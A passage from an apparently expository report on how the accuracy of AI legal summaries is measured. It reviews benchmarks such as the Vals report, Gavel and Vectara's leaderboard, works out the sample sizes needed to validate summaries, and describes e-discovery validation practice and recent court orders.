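However, these detection rates do not apply to legal work. A consultation yields a few dozen facts, while a long trial transcript may contain thousands, and a model that lists them can itself miss a retraction. Severity also varies less in medicine. A drug allergy matters to almost anyone who later treats the patient, but the importance of a notice period depends on what the client wants to do.

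In legal work, part of the list of what a summary must include often exists before anyone opens the source. A statute may specify what a minister must consider, and a buyer may instruct its lawyers to report every change-of-control clause. Such a list does not depend on a model to identify what matters. It will still lack facts that nobody expected, such as a rent change in a side letter, so someone has to add those from the documents.

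The choice of judge also affects the results. With a Gemini model, one of the simple designs caught about 20% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%, though omissions remained much harder to detect than additions. The researchers could not switch off that model's reasoning, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from reasoning and how much from the model itself.

### How well the scores agree with experts

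There is little evidence on how well automatic scores match expert marks on legal text. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PatentSumEval, which contains six models' summaries of 30 patents, 180 in all. Three master's students in computer science and engineering, who understood the technology but were not patent lawyers, rated each summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

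The ratings show the difference between faithfulness and completeness. Some models received high marks for accuracy but low marks for coverage because they omitted important patent claims, the passages that define what a patent protects. Another model changed "RIBS", the name of a synchronization method, to "bribs coordination".

Nguyen and colleagues then measured how closely automatic scores matched the students' ranking, on a scale from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. Some LLM judges reached 1.0 for accuracy or coverage. ROUGE reached 0.8 for accuracy. This may be because changing a technical term in a patent can change its meaning, which makes copied wording a reasonable sign of quality.

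A score of 1.0 probably means that the judges correctly ranked about five summarizing systems by their average scores, not that they correctly ranked all 180 summaries. Most of the patent correlations are multiples of 0.2, and 0.8 is not statistically significant, as one would expect when so few items are ranked. A judge that can identify the better system on average may still be unable to identify which summary omitted a crucial patent claim.

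The results for long government reports support this caution. The LLM judges' coverage scores had a correlation of at most 0.02 with the experts' ratings, while an entailment check reached 0.58. An entailment check does not test for omissions, so the most likely explanation for its higher correlation is that the systems that made fewer false statements also covered the reports better. The LLM judges were small open models, and larger ones may handle long reports better, but a correlation across systems would still not show that a score detects omissions.

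The sharpest disagreement between a model used as a judge and legal experts comes from a Polish study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 examination for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment from a set of facts under the candidates' time limit. The examining committee and GPT-4o each marked the judgments. GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

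The pass mark was 50 out of 100. The committee gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three models 0 out of 30, and GPT-4o gave all three 28. The committee found that the models had cited nonexistent provisions and real ones that did not fit the argument. The committee's and GPT-4o's marks were much closer for language, which suggests that GPT-4o gave too much credit to text that looked like a judgment.

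The study covers only three scripts, all judgments, which are harder to assess than summaries. The committee also knew that AI had written them, although its members said this did not affect the marks. GPT-4o is now several generations old. The result is still a good reason to test a judge against lawyers' marks before relying on it, because a user who saw only the scores of 88, 90 and 85 would have thought all three models had passed comfortably.

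Models did much better on narrower questions in the same study. Karp and colleagues had them extract details such as filing dates and fees from descriptions of 101 appeals, and GPT-4.1 was correct about 98% of the time. This task was extraction rather than grading, but the result fits the finding from clinical notes that a model is more reliable when it has a specific fact to look for.

### Whether the authority supports the claim

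A faithfulness check compares a summary only with its source, so it does not detect when the source is no longer good law. For example, an accurate summary of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) would report that a US state may not place an "undue burden" on access to abortion before a fetus is viable. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so a reader who took the summary as a statement of current constitutional law would be wrong.

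Taranukhin and Shwartz propose evaluating legal output by its "legal warrant". The authority behind a claim must exist and support the claim. It must also apply to the court, place and stage of the case, be current on the relevant date, and have the legal status that the output gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, does not warrant a statement of what the court decided. Markers apply the test to claims that could change what the reader does.

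The labels record whether an authority supports a claim directly, supports it through a legal inference, supports only a narrower version, contradicts it, discusses the subject without addressing the point, or does not apply. The markers can also record that the law is unsettled, which answers part of the objection that lawyers disagree too much for such marking to work.

They also suggest weighting errors by the harm they could cause:

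> risk-weighted error = weight of unsupported, overbroad or inapplicable claims ÷ weight of all claims made

Suppose an answer makes nine correct background claims, each with a weight of 1, and gives one wrong filing deadline with a weight of 9. The unweighted error rate is 10%, but the weighted rate is 50%. The weighted rate covers only claims that the answer makes, so if the answer left out the deadline, its error rate would be zero. Taranukhin and Shwartz measure completeness separately, as the unweighted share of expected claims that appear. An evaluator would still need a weighted completeness score to account for the importance of the missing deadline.

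The right measures depend on how the summary is used. When a lawyer wants to know what a witness said, they are faithfulness and completeness. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that summaries may need lighter records than advice about deadlines. When a summary of a judgment or regulation goes to a client as advice, someone also has to check that the law is current and applies to the client. Contracts can raise the same issue, since a faithful summary of a lease is misleading if the parties later amended the lease.

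Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that the extra checks would take experts 125 to 250 hours for a test of 250 questions. They also want experts to confirm any LLM judge's verdict on a high-risk claim. Their trial used 18 short answers that they wrote themselves, covering six questions. It shows that people can apply the labels to prepared examples, but it did not measure how often real legal tools produce claims that the law does not support.

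## How accurate legal summaries have proved in tests

In February 2025, Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published scores for four commercial legal tools and a group of human lawyers. The best tool scored 77.2% on summarizing documents, and the lawyers scored 50.3%. These scores measure how completely the summaries covered lists of required facts, not how often summaries failed.

### The Vals Legal AI Report

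Eight law firms, four of them anonymous, supplied the tasks. The summarization test had 20 requests, each with its own document. Most were for a summary of the whole document in a few paragraphs, but some were narrower, such as one for a summary of the change-of-control provisions in an investment agreement. For each request, the firms wrote a model answer or a list of the facts an answer had to include.

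The test had 197 required facts, about ten per summary. An LLM judge checked the answers against one fact at a time and marked each fact as passed or failed. The score is the share of facts that passed.

| Who wrote the summaries | Required facts included | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 152 | 77.2% |
| Harvey Assistant (Harvey) | 142 | 72.1% |
| Oliver (Vecflow) | 123 | 62.4% |
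| Vincent AI (vLex) | 116 | 58.9% |
| Lawyers | 99 | 50.3% |

Vendors could withdraw their results before publication, and LexisNexis withdrew from the summarization task after Vals AI had written the report. The published scores therefore come only from vendors that were willing to have them published. Vals AI also had a customer relationship with at least one participant.

### What the lawyers had to do

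Cognia Law, a company that supplies lawyers for outsourced work, recruited "average" independent lawyers with the relevant skills. The lawyers received the same documents and instructions as the tools, presented as an ordinary client assignment, and did not know they were taking part in a test. They had two weeks and worked without generative AI.

The lawyers were not told who would read their summaries or why, which Vals AI suggests may explain why they wrote so little. In a separate test of questions about documents, for example, the lawyers correctly answered that a contract could be terminated for breach, but left out that in some circumstances the party in breach first had time to fix the breach. All four tools mentioned this. In the summarization test too, longer answers tended to score higher, although CoCounsel did well with fairly short ones.

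The lawyers' score of 50.3% means that their summaries contained about half of the facts that lawyers at other firms had listed, not that half of what they wrote was wrong. Part of the shortfall is probably disagreement about what belongs in a summary, because two lawyers who summarize the same contract for no stated purpose will choose somewhat different facts. Some of it may also be careless reading, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

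The comparison was fair to the tools because the lawyers had equally little context. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how well a lawyer who knows the client and the transaction would summarize the same document.

### What a score of 77.2% leaves open

CoCounsel missed 45 of the 197 facts that its 20 summaries needed. If each summary needed about ten facts, the share of summaries missing at least one could be anywhere from about 25% to 100%. The misses could all have fallen in five summaries, or they could have been spread so that every summary lacked two or three facts. If they fell at random, only one or two summaries would have been complete.

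The share with a material error could be much lower, because the score gives every fact the same weight. One request concerned a new US rule on reports by investment advisers, in a document of more than 100 pages. An answer that scored 75% left out that advisers must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, but mentioned a $10,000 threshold for a different report. An adviser who relied on this summary might assume that the $10,000 threshold applied to both reports and fail to report a suspicious transfer of $7,000. Only Harvey's answer was perfect, and the other tools commonly omitted the $5,000 threshold.

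Unsupported statements hardly affect the score, because the judge checked only for the required facts. The judge's own mistakes probably raised the scores slightly, because Vals AI reviewed the failing verdicts a second time and corrected some undeserved failures, but describes no similar review of the passes.

Vals AI gives CoCounsel's score as 77.2% plus or minus 3 points. That margin is one standard error, and the usual 95% margin would be about 6 points. Even the 6-point margin is too narrow, because it treats the 197 facts as independent although they came from only 20 documents. The test therefore can't reliably show whether CoCounsel or Harvey is more accurate. The tools' lead over the lawyers is harder to attribute to chance, at least for the top two tools.

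Vals AI concluded that lawyers can use these tools for summarization "with high confidence", but it was recommending the summaries as a way to get quick insights before a more careful reading.

The tools made errors in two other parts of the study, where the relevant information was scattered. In one, they had to extract every warranty disclaimer clause from a document containing three, and none found them all. In the other, Harvey, Vincent AI and the lawyers answered 30 questions about six court transcripts, most of them scanned. Harvey scored 77.8%, Vincent AI 64.8% and the lawyers 53.7%.

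One question was how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, when she testified. Page 2 of the transcript listed three, but on page 14 two lawyers from another firm, who were there for Theranos, said they also represented her. Only Vincent AI identified this.

### Whole case files

The Vals summarization test used one document at a time, but a lawyer who takes over a lawsuit may have to absorb dozens of filings. *Gavel* tested 12 models on the files of 100 lawsuits, mostly about civil rights. The files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, with 20 cases at each of five lengths. Because 83 of the cases began in 2025, the models were unlikely to have learned about them in training.

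The researchers compared the models' summaries with summaries by legal experts at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website. Each expert summary took one to four hours to write. A checklist covered 26 kinds of information, including the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought and the terms of any settlement. Software extracted this information from both summaries and compared the two versions. It gave half credit when one version of a single detail contained the other.

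The main score, F1, combines precision and recall:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of details in the model's summary that match the expert's. Recall is the share of the expert's details that appear in the model's summary.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average F1 of 59.1 out of 100, with a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.3, GPT-5 scored 54.7, and gpt-oss 20B, the best open model, scored 52.8. The scores were this low even though the prompt defined every item on the checklist.

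Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always gave the filing date correctly, scoring 0.97 out of 1, and scored 0.80 for the judge's name. For the three items about settlements, it scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so those scores are uncertain, but omitting the terms would be serious because a new lawyer on the case might not learn what the defendant had agreed to do. The leading models also did poorly on related cases.

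Settlement terms usually appeared near the end of the file. A model that gave more weight to the beginning and end of its input should have found them, so position alone doesn't explain why they were missing from the summaries. The terms appeared only a few times, while the names of the parties recurred throughout.

Some of the omissions are explained by the models' summaries being shorter than the experts'. For the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800. Length probably doesn't explain all the omissions, since the smaller models that Elaraby and Litman tested left out many important facts even when asked for summaries as long as the experts'.

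Longer files also made the task harder for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 10% between the shortest and longest cases. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 52.6 on the shortest and 55.4 on the longest.

The researchers then had models fill in the checklist while working through the files in parts. This raised recall by an average of 28 points compared with the summaries of the top five models, and by 37 points for settlements. But the models carried early mistakes forward and recorded many details that the experts had not included, so the best overall score with this method was only 38.8. Someone then has to remove the wrong or irrelevant details.

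The researchers conclude that the models are more prone to omit information than to invent it. This is plausible and fits the results for Canadian judgments, but their precision score is weak evidence for it because they compared each summary with the expert's summary, not with the court documents. A true detail that the expert had left out lowered precision as much as an invented one, so a precision of 66.6 does not mean that a third of the details were false.

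The software that compared the summaries was also imperfect. The best of five candidate programs agreed with people on 74% of comparisons involving a single detail.

### Hallucination leaderboards and newer models

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported statements, runs a public leaderboard that measures almost the opposite of what *Gavel* measures. The current version, introduced in late 2025, has models summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects including law, medicine and finance. The prompt limits each summary to a fifth of the article's length and requires the model to use only the article and infer nothing. Vectara's detector then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

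The leaderboard reports the percentage of summaries that fail this check. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out and was much more capable, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles.

Some of this reversal may come from the instruction not to infer. A detector may flag a correct inference, such as the lease's break date, as unsupported, and a model that copies the source's wording avoids that risk. More capable models may also add true background knowledge, which the prompt forbids. Vectara's rates don't show how much of the difference comes from harmless additions like these.

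Unlike the Vals and *Gavel* scores, these percentages are the share of summaries that failed. But they combine all subjects, and any unsupported statement makes a summary fail, however minor it is. Omissions don't count. Vectara also excludes articles that a model declines to summarize, although it reports how often this happens.

Detectors that check summaries for errors also make mistakes. On one set of examples chosen for their difficulty, the best detectors were right only about half the time. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) gives an example of a model missing an error that a lawyer would consider basic. In a Korean case, the Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions, and sent the case back. A Korean model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court's reasoning.

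*Thomson* (2026), a paper about training a specialized model, uses a larger collection, with 3,269 bills from the US Congress and 1,237 from California. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each summary with a reference summary and scores it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination. Separate scores can show when a model invents little but omits a lot. But each bill is a single document, so the test doesn't involve the scattered filings that caused trouble in *Gavel*.

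Most independent scores for the newest models' legal work come from tasks other than summarizing. On October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* with 88.56%, followed closely by Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. LegalBench mainly tests analysis of text supplied in the prompt, such as identifying the legal issue or interpreting a contract clause. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* covered a test of 23 models on everyday legal problems, in which the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services.

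All the models in *Gavel* date from 2025, and late-2026 models would very probably score higher on the same files. LegalBench doesn't measure how much higher, because a model that interprets a settlement clause perfectly when given the clause may still leave it out of a summary of 14 court documents.

### Thomson Reuters' own test

The most recent evaluation of a commercial legal tool comes from its vendor. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, August 2026) reports a test of Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the company's vice president for CoCounsel's reliability. The tool finished each task in less than eight minutes, compared with an estimated average of six hours for a lawyer. Experienced lawyers judged its answer better than the expert-written reference on nearly 40% of the tasks.

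The tasks come from a collection called CoCoBench. According to Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, each has a request in a practitioner's words, supporting documents and a reference answer that lawyers wrote and reviewed. In one task, a client has received an antitrust complaint and wants a memo on the claims and possible defenses. The tool has to extract the important facts from the complaint, research the law and write the memo. The lawyers mark the whole memo, not just how well the tool condensed the complaint.

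They assess whether it is correct, complete, readable and fit for professional use. Alexander argues that a test which only checks whether an answer mentions certain points may give the same credit to an answer that merely states a legal standard as to one that applies it properly. This criticism is fair and applies to the Vals summarization test in which CoCounsel came first.

The lawyers found the tool's answer better than the reference on nearly 40% of the tasks, which is impressive for work this difficult. Some of the remaining tasks may have been ties, and even a weaker answer may have been usable. An answer that beat the reference could still contain a material error, and Alexander doesn't report how many did. The 50 tasks were a small part of the collection, which held more than 1,000 by June, according to Thomson Reuters (2026).

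Thomson Reuters built the tool, wrote the tasks and organized the marking, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. An outside group with equally experienced lawyers could get different results by choosing different tasks.

### The Australian trial

A trial in early 2024 had the opposite result from the Vals test. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, worked with Amazon Web Services to test Meta's open model Llama 2 70B. The model summarized five public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, with instructions to include mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to further regulation, along with page numbers and context. ASIC staff summarized the same submissions.

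Assessors then marked the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. The human summaries received 81% of the available points and the model's received 47%. The model often missed nuance and context and had trouble finding the right pages. The assessors thought such summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check them against the originals.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2 had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, while many current models can process a whole submission and give page references with the summary.

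Better models only partly explain why the tools beat the lawyers a year later. ASIC's staff worked for the organization that wanted the summaries and knew what to look for, while the lawyers in the Vals test received a bare request from a client they knew nothing about. An organization that wants to know whether a model can replace its own staff should therefore be careful with both results, because the useful comparison is with people who have the instructions and background knowledge its staff would have.

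### The Stanford study

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, tested how AI tools answered 202 legal research questions between March and May 2024. The tools were Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and, for comparison, GPT-4. The researchers marked the answers by hand and counted a hallucination if an answer contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The study's hallucination rates of 17% to 33% are for the legal research tools' answers, although people often quote them as rates for AI legal summaries.

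Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. These products first had to find the right law in a large collection, whereas a summarizing tool usually receives its source from the user. Some questions were also meant to mislead, such as one that asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

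In one of the study's relevant examples, Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* had treated the return of a loan's collateral as a return of part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite. This is an error in summarizing a judgment, but the study doesn't report how often such errors occur when a tool is simply given a judgment to summarize.

Research tools have since improved, although nobody has repeated the earlier test under the same conditions. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 research questions without knowing who had written each answer. ChatGPT and three specialized legal products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers who answered the questions scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%.

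Subtracting that score from 100% would not give a hallucination rate, because the markers could award partial credit. The largest legal publishers are also missing from the published results. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

In a newer Stanford study, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing which came from a model. They preferred the models' answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). This is strong evidence of how good the answers have become, but it is a preference rate, so the professors could have preferred an answer that contained a mistake if the alternative was worse.

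### How the tests compare

| Test | Does it count omissions? | Does it report failures per summary? | How close is it to real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, February 2025 | Yes, against law firms' lists | No, only the share of required facts | Commercial tools and typical requests, but no stated purpose |
| *Gavel* | Yes, against expert summaries | No, only average scores | Real case files, but general models and one kind of summary |
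| Vectara | No | Yes, for any unsupported statement its detector flags | Articles on many subjects, with a strict length limit |
| Alexander | Yes, as part of lawyers' overall review | No, only how often lawyers preferred the tool's answer | Realistic long assignments, but few details about summaries |
| Australian trial | Yes, for the points ASIC asked for | No, only the share of available points | A real agency's task, but an obsolete model |
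| Magesh and colleagues | Partly, by counting incomplete answers | No, it reports failures per research answer | Commercial tools, but no summarizing task |

None of these tests shows how many legal summaries contain a material error, which a lawyer needs to know before using summaries in place of the original documents. The tests that count omissions average them across many summaries, and the leaderboard counts failed summaries but ignores omissions. The Home Office did count failed summaries when it evaluated its asylum interview tool, although its rule for marking them needs the same scrutiny.

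Part of this gap would be easy to close. Vals AI already has a verdict on every required fact, so it could report how many of CoCounsel's 20 summaries missed at least one. If the law firms marked which facts would change their advice, Vals AI could also count the summaries that missed one of those. Finding unsupported statements would take more work, because someone would have to compare each summary with its whole source.

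Experts have rarely marked legal summaries on a large scale. Nguyen and colleagues reported that no public dataset of human-marked legal summaries was available when they built their patent collection. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* relied on one law expert, who had time to assess 40 summaries of ten Indian judgments.

All of these tests also end when someone marks the summary. They don't follow a reader who uses it to advise a client or decide a claim, so they can't show how many omissions the reader would have noticed. A lawyer who finds nothing in a summary about how a lawsuit ended might well check the file for a settlement. The same lawyer would have much less reason to check for the $5,000 threshold, because the summary that omitted it contained another figure.

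## How many summaries must be checked

A firm or department can measure its own system's failure rate by checking a sample of summaries against their sources. The ABA's Opinion 512 accepts such a test without giving a sample size. The size can be calculated once someone decides which failure rate the test must rule out.

### When every checked summary is correct

Suppose a share *p* of a system's summaries contain a material error. A summary picked at random is then sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* summaries picked independently are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, ten summaries will all be sound about 60% of the time, but 59 will all be sound slightly less than 5% of the time. A lawyer who checks 59 summaries picked this way and finds no material errors can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

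In general, a clean sample rules out the rate *p* with confidence *C* if (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no greater than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the number of summaries to check, rounded up:

> *n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The table applies the formula at 95% confidence. The last column assumes half an hour to read each contract and compare it with its summary.

| Summaries checked, all sound | Failure rates ruled out | Hours of checking |
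|---|---|---|
| 20 | Above about 14% | 10 |
| 59 | 5% and above | 30 |
| 149 | 2% and above | 75 |
| 299 | 1% and above | 150 |
| 1,497 | 0.2% and above | 749 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% and above | 1,498 |

A lawyer who reads 20 supply contracts and finds every summary correct has shown very little, because the tool could still be getting one summary in eight wrong. To show that the failure rate is no more than 0.2%, an office has to check about 1,500 summaries and find no failures.

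*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives lawyers a shortcut called the rule of three. Dividing 3 by the error rate they want to rule out gives the number of summaries they must check without finding an error, which is 150 for 2% and 300 for 1%. The size of the collection hardly matters if it is large, so 299 clean summaries are about as good evidence for five million contracts as for 50,000.

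The 95% describes how often the method gives the right answer. If the true rate is 5%, about one test in 20 will find no errors by chance. The 95% is not the probability that this particular tool's rate is below 5%, which also depends on what the lawyer knew about the tool beforehand.

### When some summaries fail

Failures do turn up in practice, as they did in the Home Office's test of its asylum interview tool. One failure among 20 summaries suggests a rate of 5%, but at 95% confidence it rules out only rates above about 22%. A larger sample can compensate for the failures:

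| Failures found | Summaries needed to rule out 5% | Summaries needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The lawyer has to choose a row before starting. Otherwise, a lawyer who finds one failure among 59 summaries could check another 34, bringing the total to 93, and accept the tool if those have no failures. That would give a tool with a true failure rate of 5% a second way to pass, raising its chance of passing from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

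Testing several prompts and reporting only the best result causes a bigger problem. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a prompt, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each on 59 new summaries. There is a 39% chance that at least one version passes with no failures. If the team reports only that result, readers won't know about the other nine tests. The team should choose its prompt first and then test it on a new sample.

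A test that allows no failures also rejects many good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 summaries without a failure. If the firm checks 181 summaries and allows up to four failures, it can still rule out a 5% failure rate, and the good tool passes about 96% of the time. This requires three times as much reading.

### A purchase with 200 contracts

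Even with a low failure rate, most large batches will contain some wrong summaries. If a buyer's lawyers summarize 200 contracts with a tool that fails 1% of the time, they should expect two wrong summaries, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The lawyers may care less about the tool in general than about these 200 summaries. Since the batch is small, each contract they read noticeably reduces the number of summaries that could still be wrong, so the calculation changes slightly. They have to read 51 randomly chosen contracts to rule out ten or more failures with 95% confidence, 155 to rule out two or more, and 190 to rule out even one. Sampling is a good way to show that a batch does not have many errors, but showing that it has none takes almost as long as reading everything.

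### Failures that the checkers miss

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every material error. If they notice only a share *d* of the failures, a clean sample that would otherwise rule out failure rates above *p* rules out only rates above *p* ÷ *d*. With reviewers who notice 70%, 59 clean results rule out only rates above about 7%, and it takes 85 to rule out rates above 5%.

An LLM judge can miss many more failures. The production judge in Fox and colleagues' study caught roughly a quarter of omissions. If a judge caught only that share of all failures, 59 clean results would rule out only failure rates above about 20%. Because such judges also flag some correct summaries, a person would have to review every flagged summary before counting failures.

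A larger sample can compensate for a checker who misses errors at random, but not for one who always misses the same kind. If nobody on the team knows that a lease requires vacant possession, the team will pass every summary that omits the condition, however many it reads.

### Choosing which summaries to check

The formula also applies only if every summary is equally likely to be selected. Lawyers who test a tool on the first 20 files in a folder, or on contracts they already know, may get a much better result than they would across the whole collection. Selecting the files with a random number generator avoids this problem and takes little effort.

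Random selection can still miss a problem that is concentrated in one kind of document. Suppose 90% of the contracts in a large collection are typed and 10% are scanned, and the tool fails on 0.5% of the typed ones and 10% of the scanned ones. The overall failure rate is about 1.5%. A random sample of 59 will contain about six scanned contracts and has a 42% chance of including no failures.

The lawyers can solve this by sampling each type separately. If they check 59 typed contracts and 59 scanned ones, they will almost certainly discover the problem with the scans. They must then weight the results by each type's share of the collection. If six summaries of scanned contracts failed and none of the typed ones did, the failure rate would be about 5% among the 118 summaries checked, but the weighted estimate for the whole collection would be only about 1%.

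The same method works for high-stakes cases. A firm can check a larger share of the contracts with its most valuable suppliers, or all of them, and report their failure rate separately. It can also search for contracts with a particular clause, such as "change of control", and sample from the results. If one contract in 20 has that clause and the tool omits it half the time, a random sample of 59 will contain only about three such contracts, and 22% of the time it will include no omissions. Sampling from the search results tests the tool on more contracts with the clause, although the search will miss clauses with unusual wording.

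Errors can also come in groups. If the tool misreads one landlord's standard lease, it will probably misread every lease on that template. A random sample of individual leases gives a fair estimate for the collection it came from. But suppose the lawyers pick ten templates and read six leases on each. If the tool gets each template entirely right or entirely wrong, those 60 leases are only as informative as ten, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 26%. A firm that wants to apply its result to future clients' leases should therefore test many templates, with only a few leases on each.

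### Retesting after a change

A test applies to one combination of model, prompt and kind of document. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers that they may need to validate again when one of these changes. Documents that arrive late raise the same issue. Practitioners interviewed by Relativity, which sells document-review software, add late documents to the current project if they are similar enough and otherwise treat them as a separate project with its own sample.

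The tester has to know when the tool has changed. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in systematic reviews of research, recommends recording the model, its version or date, the prompt and the key settings, because updates could alter the results. In a podcast on a recent court order, the lawyer Kelly Twigger says that users of some legal AI tools get requests to relaunch them almost every day, and that it is unclear whether each update needs recording (Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*). Many of these updates probably change only the software around the model, but users usually can't tell.

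Repeating the full check of 299 contracts after every monthly update would take a firm about 1,800 hours a year, roughly a full-time job. The firm could instead keep a fixed set of documents for which lawyers have already listed the required facts, and have the tool summarize those documents again after each update. Comparing the new summaries with the lists takes much less time than rereading the documents, and quickly shows whether an update has made the tool much worse.

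The fixed set becomes less useful if developers adjust the prompt until it does well on those particular documents. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that the validation sample be independent of any data used to tune the system and hidden from the person who writes the prompt. A firm should therefore use the fixed set for minor updates and draw a new random sample whenever it adopts a new model or substantially changes the prompt.

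### How electronic discovery validates its searches

Litigators already use this kind of testing to find documents. In American civil cases, each side must give the other the documents that respond to its requests. A large company may have to search millions of emails, and since about 2012 courts have allowed software to do much of the sorting. In traditional technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as responsive or not, and a program learns from their decisions how to classify or rank the rest.

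Testing became necessary partly because lawyers had greatly overestimated how much their own searches found. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 study in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%.

The main measure is recall, the share of all responsive documents that the search finds. Recall of 75% or 80% is a common target, though Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed threshold because the right level depends on the stakes. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which has an interest in courts accepting its software, but the statistical methods they describe are standard.

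Lawyers usually look for missed documents by taking a random sample of those the software has discarded. The share of discarded documents that are responsive is called elusion. A search with low elusion can still miss many of the responsive documents. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 100,000 of a million documents are responsive and the software discards 900,000. If 5% of the discarded documents are responsive, the search has missed 45,000 of the 100,000, and its recall is only 55%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, recommends sampling the documents that lawyers have reviewed as well as those discarded.

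Recall is also hard to measure when responsive documents are rare. In another of the article's examples, lawyers sample 1,500 discarded documents from a collection in which about 2% are responsive, and find ten misses. Their best estimate of recall is 67%, but actual recall could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. A test of summaries has the same difficulty with rare but important clauses.

Opposing lawyers sometimes negotiate the sample size. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), according to Sidley, one side wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and the other wanted 95% confidence with a margin of 5 points. Under the usual cautious assumption that half the documents have the property being measured, these proposals require samples of about 3,400 and 385 documents, respectively.

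### What courts have required of generative AI

Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* noted that, at the start of 2026, courts had not said how lawyers should measure a generative model's error rate or how much validation would be enough. Three orders from the federal court for northern California that summer gave partial and rather different answers.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on June 30, LinkedIn had used Relativity's generative tool, aiR, to make the final decision on which documents were responsive. Lawyers checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs did not object to the tool but asked for its estimated elusion and document error rate. The court treated aiR like earlier review software and denied the request because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*,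 2026). This put the plaintiffs in a difficult position, since the figures they were denied might have been the best evidence of a deficiency.

Two days later, another judge of the same court took a more open approach in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, a case about conventional software. The FTC suspected Uber's reviewers were training the program to exclude too many documents. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the judge ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that the reviewers had marked as non-responsive. If the FTC found no mistakes in the sample, it could rule out an error rate of about 1% or more among all the documents marked that way. The judge refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the production deadline was only 11 days away.

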